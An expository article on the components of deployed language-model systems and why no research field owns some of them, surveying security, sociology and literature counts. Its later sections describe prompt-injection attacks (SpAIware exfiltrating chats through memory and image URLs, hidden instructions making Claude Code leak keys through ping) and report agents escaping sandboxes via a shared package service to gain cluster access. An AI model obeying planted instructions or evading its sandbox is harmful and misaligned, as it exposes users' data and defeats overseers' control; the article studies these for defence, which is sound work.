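# Parts of AI systems that no research community takes responsibility for

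## The parts of an AI system and the people who test them

An AI product such as a customer-service chatbot consists of a model and a good deal of ordinary software. The model, a large language model (LLM), is a very large file of numbers that does nothing on its own. Other programs load it, convert text into a form it can process, run the arithmetic and act on the output. Several professions test these products, but each has its own idea of what it is testing, and together their tests may not cover the whole product. Everyone could therefore be relying on some part that nobody examines.

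### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop, opens the chat window and types "refund order 4471". The shop runs a downloadable model on its own servers. If it rented a model from a vendor, the steps would be much the same, but the shop couldn't see most of the middle ones. The vendor's interface usually takes in and returns plain text and hides the details, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent.

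The request starts in the application, which is the shop's web software. This includes the login page, chat window, customer database and business rules such as a limit on refunds. The application attaches the customer's identity to the message. When it goes wrong, the customer gets an error page or sees somebody else's orders.

Next, another program adds the shop's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a description of the tools the model may use. The result is a list of messages, each with a role ("system" for the shop's instructions, "user" for the customer). A model can only continue a single sequence, so a small script that comes with it, the chat template, joins the messages into one input, with markers that show where each begins and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a manual page from the company that hosts most openly available models, gives the example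 of two models built from the same base model that expect different markers. With the wrong markers, they perform drastically worse. If the marker that opens the model's own turn is missing, the model may continue writing the customer's complaint instead of answering it. An earlier post from the company, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, warned of "severe, silent performance degradation". Nothing crashes, so the customer sees only that the assistant answers poorly.

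The tokeniser then cuts the input into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece, or token, with its number. It cuts according to how often strings occur in text, not by meaning, so "4471" may come out as one piece or several. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) cites earlier work in which arbitrary cuts through numbers and dates interfered with arithmetic and reasoning about time. Its own experiment concerns a different problem, that several sequences of token numbers can stand for the same text. In one vocabulary, "unbelievable" can be either the single number 66917 or the sequence 602, 8145, 179086. The researchers put brackets around 5 per cent of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. Over more than 11,000 attempts, models of every size sometimes produced new numbers that decoded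 to the old word. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a change of numbers for a change of word. A model that copied the word but cut it differently would produce the same result, so the experiment is better evidence that the ambiguity exists than of why the edits failed. In the shop, a tokeniser problem might appear as a misread date or a wrong digit in an order number.

The numbers now go to the serving engine, the software that loads the model's weights (the numbers in its file) and runs it for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are open-source examples. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains each part of vLLM. Its scheduler keeps one queue of waiting requests and one of running requests, and at each step selects which go forward, either in order of arrival or by priority. The refund request needs one pass over all its tokens and then, in the simplest case, another pass for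 every token of the reply. To avoid repeating work, the engine keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a request of 17 tokens takes two blocks. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks, which saves a lot of computing here because every conversation with the shop opens with the same standing instructions. When blocks run out, some requests wait and others lose their stored results and have to repeat the computation, so the customer sees a slow reply or a frozen window. A mix-up of blocks would be worse, because the reply would then draw on someone else's text.

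The arithmetic happens in kernels, numerical routines that engineers write for a particular kind of chip. For speed, vLLM joins its current users' requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to keep each request from drawing on the others. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. A small error in a kernel can go unnoticed indefinitely because it shifts a score only slightly and only occasionally changes which word comes out.

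The sampler uses these scores to pick the next token. Depending on its settings, it always picks the highest-scoring token or draws at random from the more likely ones. It can also keep the output in a required format by setting the scores of disallowed tokens to minus infinity. The engine repeats the cycle until it reaches a stop condition, such as an end marker or a length limit, and turns the tokens back into text. Bad settings produce rambling, phrases that repeat over and over, or replies that stop mid-sentence.

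Many faults in serving engines are quiet in this way. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 929 bugs from five engines into six types of symptom: crashes, unexpected output, features that fail, abnormal performance, hangs, and silent errors, in which something goes wrong internally and the engine does not detect it. Over 35 per cent of the bugs had a symptom other than a crash. The sample came from closed reports with a bug label, so it excludes faults that no user noticed, and the true share of quiet faults is probably higher.

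For order 4471, the model outputs text that amounts to "call the refund tool for order 4471", in whatever format it learned in training. The output parser has to extract that command before the refund can be made. According to vLLM's manual page *Tool Calling*, the operator selects one of more than twenty parsers when starting the server, because different model families write their calls differently. If the model is free to decide whether to call a tool, nothing constrains the format as it writes, and the details of the call may be malformed. Two stricter modes guarantee a call that the parser can read, but not a sensible one. vLLM also accepts a "strict" setting, which enforces the format on OpenAI's service. vLLM ignores the setting and accepts it only so that existing programs keep working. If the parser misses the call, the customer gets no refund and sees either a scrap of code or a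 polite message in the chat window.

A call that the parser can read goes to the agent harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out its requests. The harness also put together the list of messages at the start. Bolin describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model. One turn of conversation can include hundreds of tool calls, and since a model can take in only so much text, the harness also condenses the history when it grows too long. A fault in the loop might cause the harness to issue a refund twice, or to drop one of the shop's rules while condensing. People use the word "harness" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and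 the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses it only for the loop and puts the instructions, tool descriptions and parsing rules under "scaffolding", but notes that several well-known products use "harness" for everything except the model.

The refund tool is a small program that sends requests to the payment system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains a sample task in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. The test checks the shop's records as well as the conversation, because an agent can report a refund that was never entered in the database. The customer would then get a confirmation but no money. It also matters which program enforces the limit of 100. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a restricted area, but Bolin notes that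 tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. If a shop uses somebody else's refund tool, the amount could go unchecked by both the agent program and the tool.

The last part is the log. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend that it record the details of each tool call, the model version, any human approvals and the documents the model consulted, in addition to prompts and replies. Customers never see a faulty log, but it affects them weeks later, when they dispute a refund and nobody can reconstruct what happened.

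### Four groups of testers

The people who test these parts share some vocabulary. Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the entry for a single vulnerability in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A vendor's disclosure policy states which flaws outsiders may report, and how. A bug bounty pays for reports within a stated scope. Fuzzing automatically tests a system with a large number of varied inputs to find any that make it fail.

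Two more terms are specific to language models. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own rules, as when the customer talks the agent into a refund that its instructions forbid. A prompt injection is text from a third party, such as a line in a product review the agent reads, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Natanzi and Tang separate the two less sharply, saying that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal.

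AI red-teaming means testing an AI model or product by trying to make it behave harmfully or break its rules. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The idea reached computer security in the 1980s and spread to AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) contrasts red-teaming with penetration testing, in which experts look for ways into a computer system. Red-teamers report either a harmful reply and the prompt that produced it, or a success rate over many prompts. Their results appear in papers and in the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Some papers go to conferences that cover both AI and computer security, such as the Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security, where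 Majumdar and colleagues published theirs.

They complain that red-teamers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. They want red teams to follow a product through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. They base this argument on the literature and on experience in security, not on a count of red-teaming exercises, but it fits how red-teamers work. A red-teamer types text and reads the reply. Every attempt passes through the template, the tokeniser and the sampler, but red-teamers still record a strange reply as the model's behaviour, usually assuming that the software in between worked correctly.

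Formal verification researchers prove mathematically that a program or model meets a stated specification. For a program, the specification might be that it never writes outside its own memory. For an image classifier, it might be that no sufficiently small change to a picture alters the label. Researchers count a proof, or a counterexample that refutes the claim, as a result, and publish both at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification. They usually have to assume, rather than prove, that the specification captures what people want and that the chip, the compiler and the rounding of numbers match their mathematical descriptions.

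The shop's payment code is familiar to application security specialists, who find and fix exploitable flaws in software products. They ask what an attacker could read, change or shut down. They accept a finding once somebody else can reproduce it, and it then leads to a patch, a CVE or a bounty payment. They present new techniques at security conferences such as USENIX Security and Black Hat. These specialists tend not to look inside the model, and they treat its odd replies as another team's responsibility. Natanzi and Tang draw a similar boundary from the AI side, although people who disagree over whether AI security is a separate field would draw it elsewhere. Their survey includes general web, cloud and software flaws only where a language model changes the route or the effect of the attack. It therefore excludes an attacker typing database commands into an ordinary web form, but includes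 the same attack if the model writes the database query. The survey does name the tokeniser as something an attacker might tamper with before the shop downloads it.

Operations engineers deploy the system, keep it running and respond when it fails. They study the live service, mostly through measurements such as response time, error rate and memory use. Their typical result is an incident report that explains what broke and why. Most of these reports stay inside the company, but a few reach public status pages or practitioners' conferences such as SREcon. There is also some academic work. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a failure back to its cause, argues that services built on language models need methods informed by the engine's internals. It cites an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library in which the existing tests had missed most of the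 bugs. Operations engineers work on the assumption that a service which answers promptly and without error codes is giving the right answers, which is false for the bugs that Liu and colleagues class as silent errors or unexpected output.

### When a part counts as unclaimed

An unclaimed component is a part of an AI system that fails all or most of three tests:

- Research venues invite work on it.
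- Someone accepts or rewards reports of its flaws.
- Someone's job includes its security.

The shop's login page clearly has people responsible for testing it. Security conferences invite papers on authentication, bug bounties routinely cover login bypasses, and application security teams include login pages in their work from the first day. Login bypasses are so familiar that Anthropic's sample task for a coding agent is to fix a login that lets people in when the password field is empty.

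Counting guidelines in the AI literature can make a component look unclaimed when another field already covers it, as with the login page. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) searched four academic databases for advice on the secure architecture of AI systems and kept three of 1,161 articles. They drew 16 guidelines from these and matched them to eight typical components, but the user interface and the business logic had no guideline of their own. The login page is part of the user interface, and decades of work on web security apply to it. The gap for business logic, which surprised Schneider and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. Business logic includes the shop's own code for deciding what to do with a model's output, and ordinary advice on web software isn't written for a component that may answer the same question differently each time. Still,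 both gaps are weak evidence because the guidelines came from only three articles.

The tests concern different people, so a component can pass one and fail another. A conference may invite papers on tokenisers while no vendor takes reports about them. A bounty that covers "all our code" formally accepts reports on parts that no outsider has examined. Job descriptions can also vary between companies, so the same parser may have an owner at a large vendor and none at a small one.

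A bad outcome also doesn't show whether anyone studies the part that failed or is responsible for it. Suppose a shop refunds order 4471 twice because its output parser read one tool call as two. Perhaps nobody studies such parsers, and the shop's engineers had no method for testing theirs. Perhaps good methods exist, but nobody was responsible for using them. The vLLM project, for example, invites users to contribute parsers for models it does not yet support, and leaves the caller to handle the resulting tool calls. The caller may assume that vLLM's developers have checked the parser, and the company that trained the model may never have seen it. Or perhaps researchers know the problem well and an engineer is responsible for the parser, but she made a mistake. More research would help only in the first case. In the second, someone has to be made responsible for the parser, and in the third,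 someone has to fix the mistake.

Weak security is therefore poor evidence of neglect. Prompt injection has a large research literature and appears in every major list of risks to language-model applications. Yet *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that no AI agent is secure against it. The guide attributes this to the models' lack of a rigorous way to separate instructions from data. Nor does neglect show that a component is weak. A tokeniser that no security researcher has examined may work perfectly well, and only testing can establish whether it does.

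## Arguments about why some parts have no responsible field

The remedy for a neglected tokeniser or output parser depends on why nobody looks after it. Sociologists and economists have proposed at least four reasons that could apply, three of them before large language models existed. More than one may be true, since a parser can lack both a research field and an owner. But each reason would produce gaps in different places, so evidence about where the gaps are can favour one over another.

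### Professions and their territory

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, explained the history of professions as a contest over work. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review, summarises the theory, which he set out in a 1988 book of the same name. Each profession has a jurisdiction, a class of problems that its members treat as theirs to solve, and professions compete for jurisdictions. Unlike other occupations, professions have abstract knowledge, which lets their members treat an unfamiliar problem as a case of something they already understand and so take it over. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 article about American and English lawyers, Abbott called this competition "the determining fact in the history of professions".

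New technology can weaken a profession's control over its work or create an area of work that no profession controls. One example in the review is user experience design, the work of fitting products to the people who use them. Computer scientists ignored it, and some of the schools that train information professionals now teach it.

Some parts of the shop's chatbot fit badly into any existing profession's way of seeing. None of the four groups of testers, for instance, looks for findings such as a tokeniser encoding one word in two ways. If Abbott is right, gaps should appear in new parts that no group can easily describe in its own terms, and they should close once someone sees a benefit in taking the work. It would count against him if a part stayed vacant for many years despite offering money and standing to whoever took it, or if several professions claimed a part and none tested it.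 The review acknowledges that the theory has many variables and no formula for weighting them, so it can indicate where contests will break out but not who will win. Having so many unweighted variables also makes the theory easy to fit to almost any gap after the fact.

### Research that goes undone

Unlike Abbott's theory, which concerns work, *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) concerns knowledge. The paper defines undone science as research that social movements or other civic groups think would benefit society, but that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored. Research is expensive, and powerful groups in government and industry set the priorities of public and private funders, so researchers tend to study what matters to those groups. The paper describes this as only a tendency, because funders disagree and some research needs no outside money.

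One of their cases shows how the choice of what to study can leave a subject neglected. American and Canadian regulators assessed industrial chlorine compounds one at a time, although there were tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands, which was too many to ever finish. Greenpeace and a commission that advises both governments wanted regulators to treat the whole class as suspect. Meanwhile, chemists did little systematic work on chlorine-free alternatives.

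Most published research on machine-learning security likewise examined a single model in isolation and scored it by "robust accuracy", the share of deliberately altered inputs that it still classifies correctly. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems at Microsoft with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process data it was never meant to handle, and making each model more accurate did not fix this. Evtimov and colleagues grant that shared benchmarks have driven some of the field's most important advances. But finding a flaw in the code between two models does not improve a robust-accuracy score, which may be one reason why few people looked for such flaws.

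If this explanation is right, the gaps should lie where work brings neither a grant nor a result that colleagues will recognise. It would be wrong if funders offered money for research on output parsers and conferences invited papers on them, but hardly anyone submitted one. It would also be wrong if many such papers appeared without either reward. Even in the original cases, money was only one influence. Some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink moderately because campaigners for abstinence had made the subject taboo.

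The concept of undone science fits tokenisers and parsers imperfectly. Three of the four original cases come from environmental and health research, and Frickel and colleagues leave open whether the same holds in other sciences. They also count a gap as undone science only if somebody has noticed it and wants it filled, as when campaigners demanded research on chlorine. If nobody has thought of studying the tokeniser, its neglect needs a different explanation.

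### Modules and other people's responsibilities

Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that this habit also shapes what engineers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 AI engineers and conclude that developers readily acknowledge possible harms but see dealing with them as a job for the previous or next person in the chain. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, attributes this to modular design, which spreads knowledge of a problem over many people, when an engineer has to know something about a problem to feel responsible for it.

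Sometimes nobody has the relevant knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, so it may not appear until a customer uses the system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) says that poor records make it hard to find where things went wrong after a failure, and that each participant can plausibly blame another. It calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

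Modularity may explain why the chat template is neglected. The company that trained the model writes the template, the serving engine's developers write the code that runs it, and the shop using the model supplies the messages that go into it. Each has some reason to think that another has checked the result. If modularity is the cause, gaps should appear where one organisation's work meets another's, and should grow with the number of organisations involved. A company that trains its own model, writes its own engine and sells the finished product should have fewer gaps. Widder and Nafus were mainly concerned with engineers outside such companies. If integrated companies neglect the same parts just as badly, the supply chain is probably not the cause, although the division into teams inside a company might be.

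Their own findings limit the argument. Engineers working on equally modular systems did attend to privacy and some kinds of bias once laws and public scandals had turned these into definite tasks. Modular design seems to make a problem easy to leave to others without preventing anyone from taking it up. The interviews were also about ethical harms, so the findings may not apply to technical faults. An engineer who considers misuse the customer's concern may still feel fully responsible for a crash in her own parser.

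### Costs that fall on someone else

The economic explanation comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge. If an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer mistaken or dishonest. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is not a clean experiment, but a lack of technical knowledge does not easily explain the difference. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

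Anderson adds two reasons why the market does not correct this. First, many software products become more valuable as more people use them, so the first supplier to attract a crowd may keep it. It is then rational to ship early and repair later, and to leave out security features that would annoy the developers a platform needs to attract. Second, buyers cannot judge the quality of what they are getting. In an example Anderson borrows from economics, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will not pay $3,000 for any car, so the owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, a company cannot see how carefully anyone tested the parser in the serving engine it uses, so careful testing earns the supplier little.

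If the parser reads one refund request as two, the shop pays twice, at no expense to the programmer who wrote the parser. If it misreads a date and a customer loses her refund, the shop may never notice. Anderson's argument suggests that companies will fix faults that raise their own bills, such as crashes and wasted computing time, and neglect faults that give other people wrong answers without being noticed. The argument would be weaker if suppliers neglected parts whose failures cost them a lot of money, or if a change in liability didn't affect what they tested.

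### The case for LangSec

Unlike the previous four explanations, *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) names a field that should take over the neglected parts, language-theoretic security (LangSec). LangSec is a research programme that treats input handling as a problem of formal languages and their parsers. Its central idea is that a sufficiently complicated parser becomes a machine that its input can program. Attackers look for small unintended behaviours in the parser and combine them into a malicious program.

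Von Hippel and Miyazono apply this to two features of AI products. One is structured output, a reply in a fixed format that other software can read, such as a record with a name as text and an age as a whole number. Developers commonly ask the model for that format and then run a parser on the reply. If the reply is malformed, the program may report an error or continue with a record that lacks the name. As developers asked for richer formats, toolmakers added features to their parsers with little thought for the growing complexity. The parser usually runs alongside the application's main code without isolation. An attacker who cannot reach the parser directly can still write text that leads the model to produce output that harms the parser. Parsers for model output therefore can't assume anything about their input. They also need to give clear error messages, because the application may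 send these back to the model and ask for a corrected reply.

The other feature is tool use. The tools typically run on the same server as the rest of the application, and they still have all their old weaknesses. If a database tool runs any query the model writes, anyone who can plant a prompt injection can attack the database. Von Hippel and Miyazono propose restricting the model's queries to a small, safe language defined in advance and enforcing rules such as "this tool never deletes data". Where that is too hard, they suggest having the tool work on a temporary copy of the database.

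To show how common the two features are, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2 per cent of requests involved structured output and 32.7 per cent involved tool calls. The two groups barely overlapped, so roughly half of all requests used one or the other. The figures cover one company's customers at one time, and they measure how much traffic depends on such software, not how often it fails.

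They also surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, and call the results anecdotal. Four of the five used structured output, four had security concerns, and one had developed their own parser. Since only one had done so, improvised parsers may not be multiplying everywhere. If most companies use an established parser, there are fewer to examine, but a flaw in a popular one affects many more products.

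Von Hippel and Miyazono knew of only one earlier project that had studied language models from a LangSec perspective, and it covered neither structured output nor tool use. They also mention software called LANGSEC that controls how AI systems query databases, whose developers had apparently never heard of the research field. So LangSec researchers had hardly touched the subject, but other people were working on parts of it under other names. Abbott would see the paper as a bid for territory, because it describes a new problem in terms that an existing group has already mastered. The paper gives reason to expect flaws wherever software parses or acts on a model's text, especially where the format is complicated, but no reason to expect them in the sampler or the kernels.

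### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that agent security belongs to systems security, and that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. A component called a reference monitor would check each of the model's requests against an explicit policy before allowing it. The monitor, the policy, the operating system and the isolation mechanisms together form the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the rest to be safe. In an earlier and longer report, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), much of the same group (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues) complained that most of the literature on agent security took the standpoint of AI research and made little use of decades of work on securing systems.

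The evidence in the 2026 paper is eleven real attacks on agents, each matched to the established security principles that the product broke. One attack, known as SpAIware, targeted ChatGPT's Mac app, which could remember things about a user between conversations. An attacker hid instructions in a document or web page. When the app read them, it saved them as a memory, and from then on it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text.

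The application lacked three protections. Text from a stranger could enter a store that the application treated as the user's own preferences, the application could contact any server whether or not the task required it, and nothing stopped private text from leaving. A defender could have stopped the attack by keeping untrusted pages from creating memories, or by loading images only from approved addresses. The paper's text lists the unrestricted access to servers as a breach of "least privilege", the principle that a component should have only the permissions it needs. Its summary table does not count that breach, which suggests that matching attacks to principles takes some judgement.

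Another attack targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Whoever drew up the list of safe commands had apparently overlooked this side effect. The paper objects that the agent did not need every command, with any arguments, at all times. Limiting the addresses it could look up, or keeping the keys out of its reach, would have prevented the theft.

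According to the paper, all eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow, under which sensitive data must not reach untrusted places. This finding is less impressive than it sounds, because several of the attacks are data thefts by definition, and anyone who already knows how an attack worked can usually name a principle that would have stopped it. The cases do show that serious flaws occur in the harness and its tools, and that people look for them there, since someone found and published all eleven.

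The argument applies to the point where an agent acts on the outside world, so it has little bearing on the tokeniser, the chat template or the serving engine. A reference monitor could block a refund above the limit. But if an earlier fault changed order 4471 to order 4417, and the refund for 4417 was within the limit, the monitor would allow it.

The paper also discusses a case with no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they could all write to a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate and to get around their network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that this sandbox broke known rules, because the package service would make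 outside requests on the agents' behalf and the agents shared a place to write. A reader could instead conclude that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable model. On either reading, the weak point was ordinary infrastructure that few people would think of as part of an AI system.

### Merging the fields, separating them, or applying what exists

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice of simulating attacks on an organisation's computer systems. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness counts as AI or as software, and two components that are each secure can be insecure in combination. Citing a comparison of the two literatures, Sinha and colleagues say that the two communities work mostly separately. Cyber red-teaming already has agreed rules for engagements, disclosure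 procedures and well-maintained tools, and it has expanded before to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red teams that mix several kinds of expertise.

Sinha and colleagues also report the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from software, so each type of red team should concentrate on the problems specific to its own subject. Supporters of this view propose separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They fear that adopting the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Their best example is that programmers can often patch a software vulnerability with a small change to the code, whereas researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier and have made little progress in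 preventing it.

Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has flaws that cannot be patched. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Defenders block the known attacks and add layers of protection. These examples show that an unpatchable flaw can still belong to cybersecurity, but not that cybersecurity's procedures suit a field where such flaws are normal. Sinha and Grimes both work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has long been a centre for coordinating software disclosures, so this is another case of an established field claiming a new area.

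If the case for merging is right, the worst gaps should be where the model and the software meet, in output parsers and harnesses, and mixed teams should find flaws there that separate teams miss. Merging would help less with a part that both communities ignore, such as a tokeniser, because the combined group could overlook it too. If the case for separation is right, the gaps should be in the model's own behaviour, where someone reporting a flaw has no patch to request and no obvious place to list it in a catalogue of software flaws, while parsers and serving engines, which are ordinary code, should be in reasonable shape. If parsers and serving engines are neglected instead, separate institutions would address the wrong problem and might make the neglect worse. SpAIware, for example, needed both a model that followed planted instructions and an application that loaded any image, so two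 separate disclosure centres could each have referred it to the other.

A simpler position is that application security already covers all these parts and companies only have to apply it. On this view, a parser needs the same protection whoever wrote its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes close to this when it calls agent security an instance of computer security, but it also says that agents do not map naturally onto established designs. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent asked to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" needs access to one page and one comment box, but nobody knows that until the user types the request, and the next request may need something else. If a second model sets the permissions and refuses 99 per cent of improper requests,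 attackers will search for the remaining 1 per cent. It is also hard to decide where to enforce a rule, because a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a policy about clicks means very little. An agent also cannot ignore all the instructions it finds while working, because a tool's manual consists of instructions.

These objections mostly concern permissions for agents and hardly affect the claim that familiar methods would work on a serving engine or a parser. If that claim is right, gaps should depend more on budgets and deadlines than on the type of component. The same parser would be well tested at a careful company and untested at a hurried one. The first people to try standard methods such as fuzzing on a neglected part should also find many flaws quickly, without any new theory. But fuzzing works best when failure is obvious, as in a crash. If a tokeniser returns valid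 but wrong numbers, the tester first has to define the right answer, and application security has no ready-made definition.

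## What counts of research papers show

If a part of an AI system has no research field, few papers should deal with it. To check, researchers choose a corpus, the set of papers they will count, usually by searching databases for certain words and discarding papers outside stated limits. They then code each paper, assigning it to a category such as a component, a stage of an attack or a type of defence, and compare the totals. Some also record who writes with whom, or who cites whom, to see whether groups working on related problems are in contact.

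The choice of corpus can make a gap appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Suppose someone wants to know how well researchers have covered output parsers. A search for papers containing both "language model" and "attack" would make parsers look neglected, because it would miss the older work on parsing hostile input. A search for "parser" and "fuzzing" would find that work, but it would make output parsers look thoroughly studied, because it would also return many papers about image files and network messages that never consider what a model might write. Broad categories can also hide a gap. If papers on parsers are counted under "tools", the total for that category may be large even though hardly any of its papers concern parsing.

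A low count may also reflect what interested earlier reviewers. *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on red-teaming generative models, says that previous surveys often overlooked the safety of applications built on language models, or covered it only briefly.

### Two literatures on red-teaming

*What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, compares two of the groups that might test the shop's chatbot. It reviews 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the report, use its results to argue for merging the two practices.

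One chart shows which stages of a red-team exercise are mentioned in a set of AI papers and a set of cyber papers. In pre-engagement, the team and its client agree on goals, limits and legal protection. Scanning finds machines and services that an attacker could reach, and vulnerability analysis identifies which of their weaknesses are worth attacking. Exploitation is the attack itself, which the chart divides into attacks on an AI component and conventional attacks. All 99 AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

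So none of the 168 papers describes a team doing both kinds of exploitation. Some attacks on the shop, such as one that reaches the output parser through the model, would need both.

Part of this contrast comes from how the two sets were defined. A paper on AI red-teaming is almost by definition about attacking an AI model, so 99 out of 99 is unsurprising. The zero among the cyber papers is more informative, although papers written before companies had chatbots could not have described attacks on them. Some stages may also be missing from the AI papers because they did not apply. An academic who downloads an open model and attacks it on her own computer has no client to negotiate with and no network to scan. Company teams may go through every stage and publish only the successful prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what red-teamers write up than of what they do.

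*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, the security company Adversa AI's summary of the report, gives more detailed figures. According to the summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through prompts. About 5 per cent covered the databases that a model draws on, 1 per cent covered training data pipelines, and none covered deployment infrastructure, the category closest to a serving engine. Only 8 of the 99 papers reported telling the affected company about a flaw in the customary way.

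These numbers need some caution because Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the broader testing it recommends. The same summary also gives the share of jailbreaking as 85 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 93 papers out of 99. But the count of zero for infrastructure is consistent with Sinha and colleagues, who say that most AI red-teaming tools are research code and ignore much of the software that surrounds a model in a real product.

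### Agent security by layer and timescale

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) looks for gaps within a single literature. The survey places 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 on a grid of seven layers and four timescales.

The layers are parts or aspects of an agent. "Foundation" is the trained model, and "cognitive" is its planning and reasoning. Memory and tool execution each have a layer. "Coordination" covers interactions with other agents, "ecosystem" covers the packages, tool servers and models that a developer installs, and "governance" covers logs and accountability.

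The timescale is the delay between planting an attack and the harm. In the first class, a malicious product review might make a shop's agent issue a refund in its next output. In the second, the review might change the agent's plan so that it issues the refund later in the same session. In the third, the harm comes in a later session. Chu imagines a help-desk agent that reads a PDF containing an instruction in microscopic text to approve one user's refunds above $500 without checking. The agent saves this as a memory. Six weeks later it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000, and the logs of both sessions look routine. The fourth class is not tied to sessions. Either someone has trained a hidden behaviour into the model that a trigger will set off, or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually without an attack.

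Chu made 144 assignments of papers to cells, with some papers belonging in more than one. A dagger marks the cells for which the survey found no defence.

| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | Dormant or drifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9† | 4† | 6† | 32 |
| Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3† | 27 |
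| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1† | 15 |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1† | 0† | 12 |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

The sparsest region of the grid is the bottom right, where the last three layers meet the two slowest timescales. These six cells hold 9 assignments, or 6.3 per cent of the total. If researchers had spread their work evenly over the grid, they would hold about 31.

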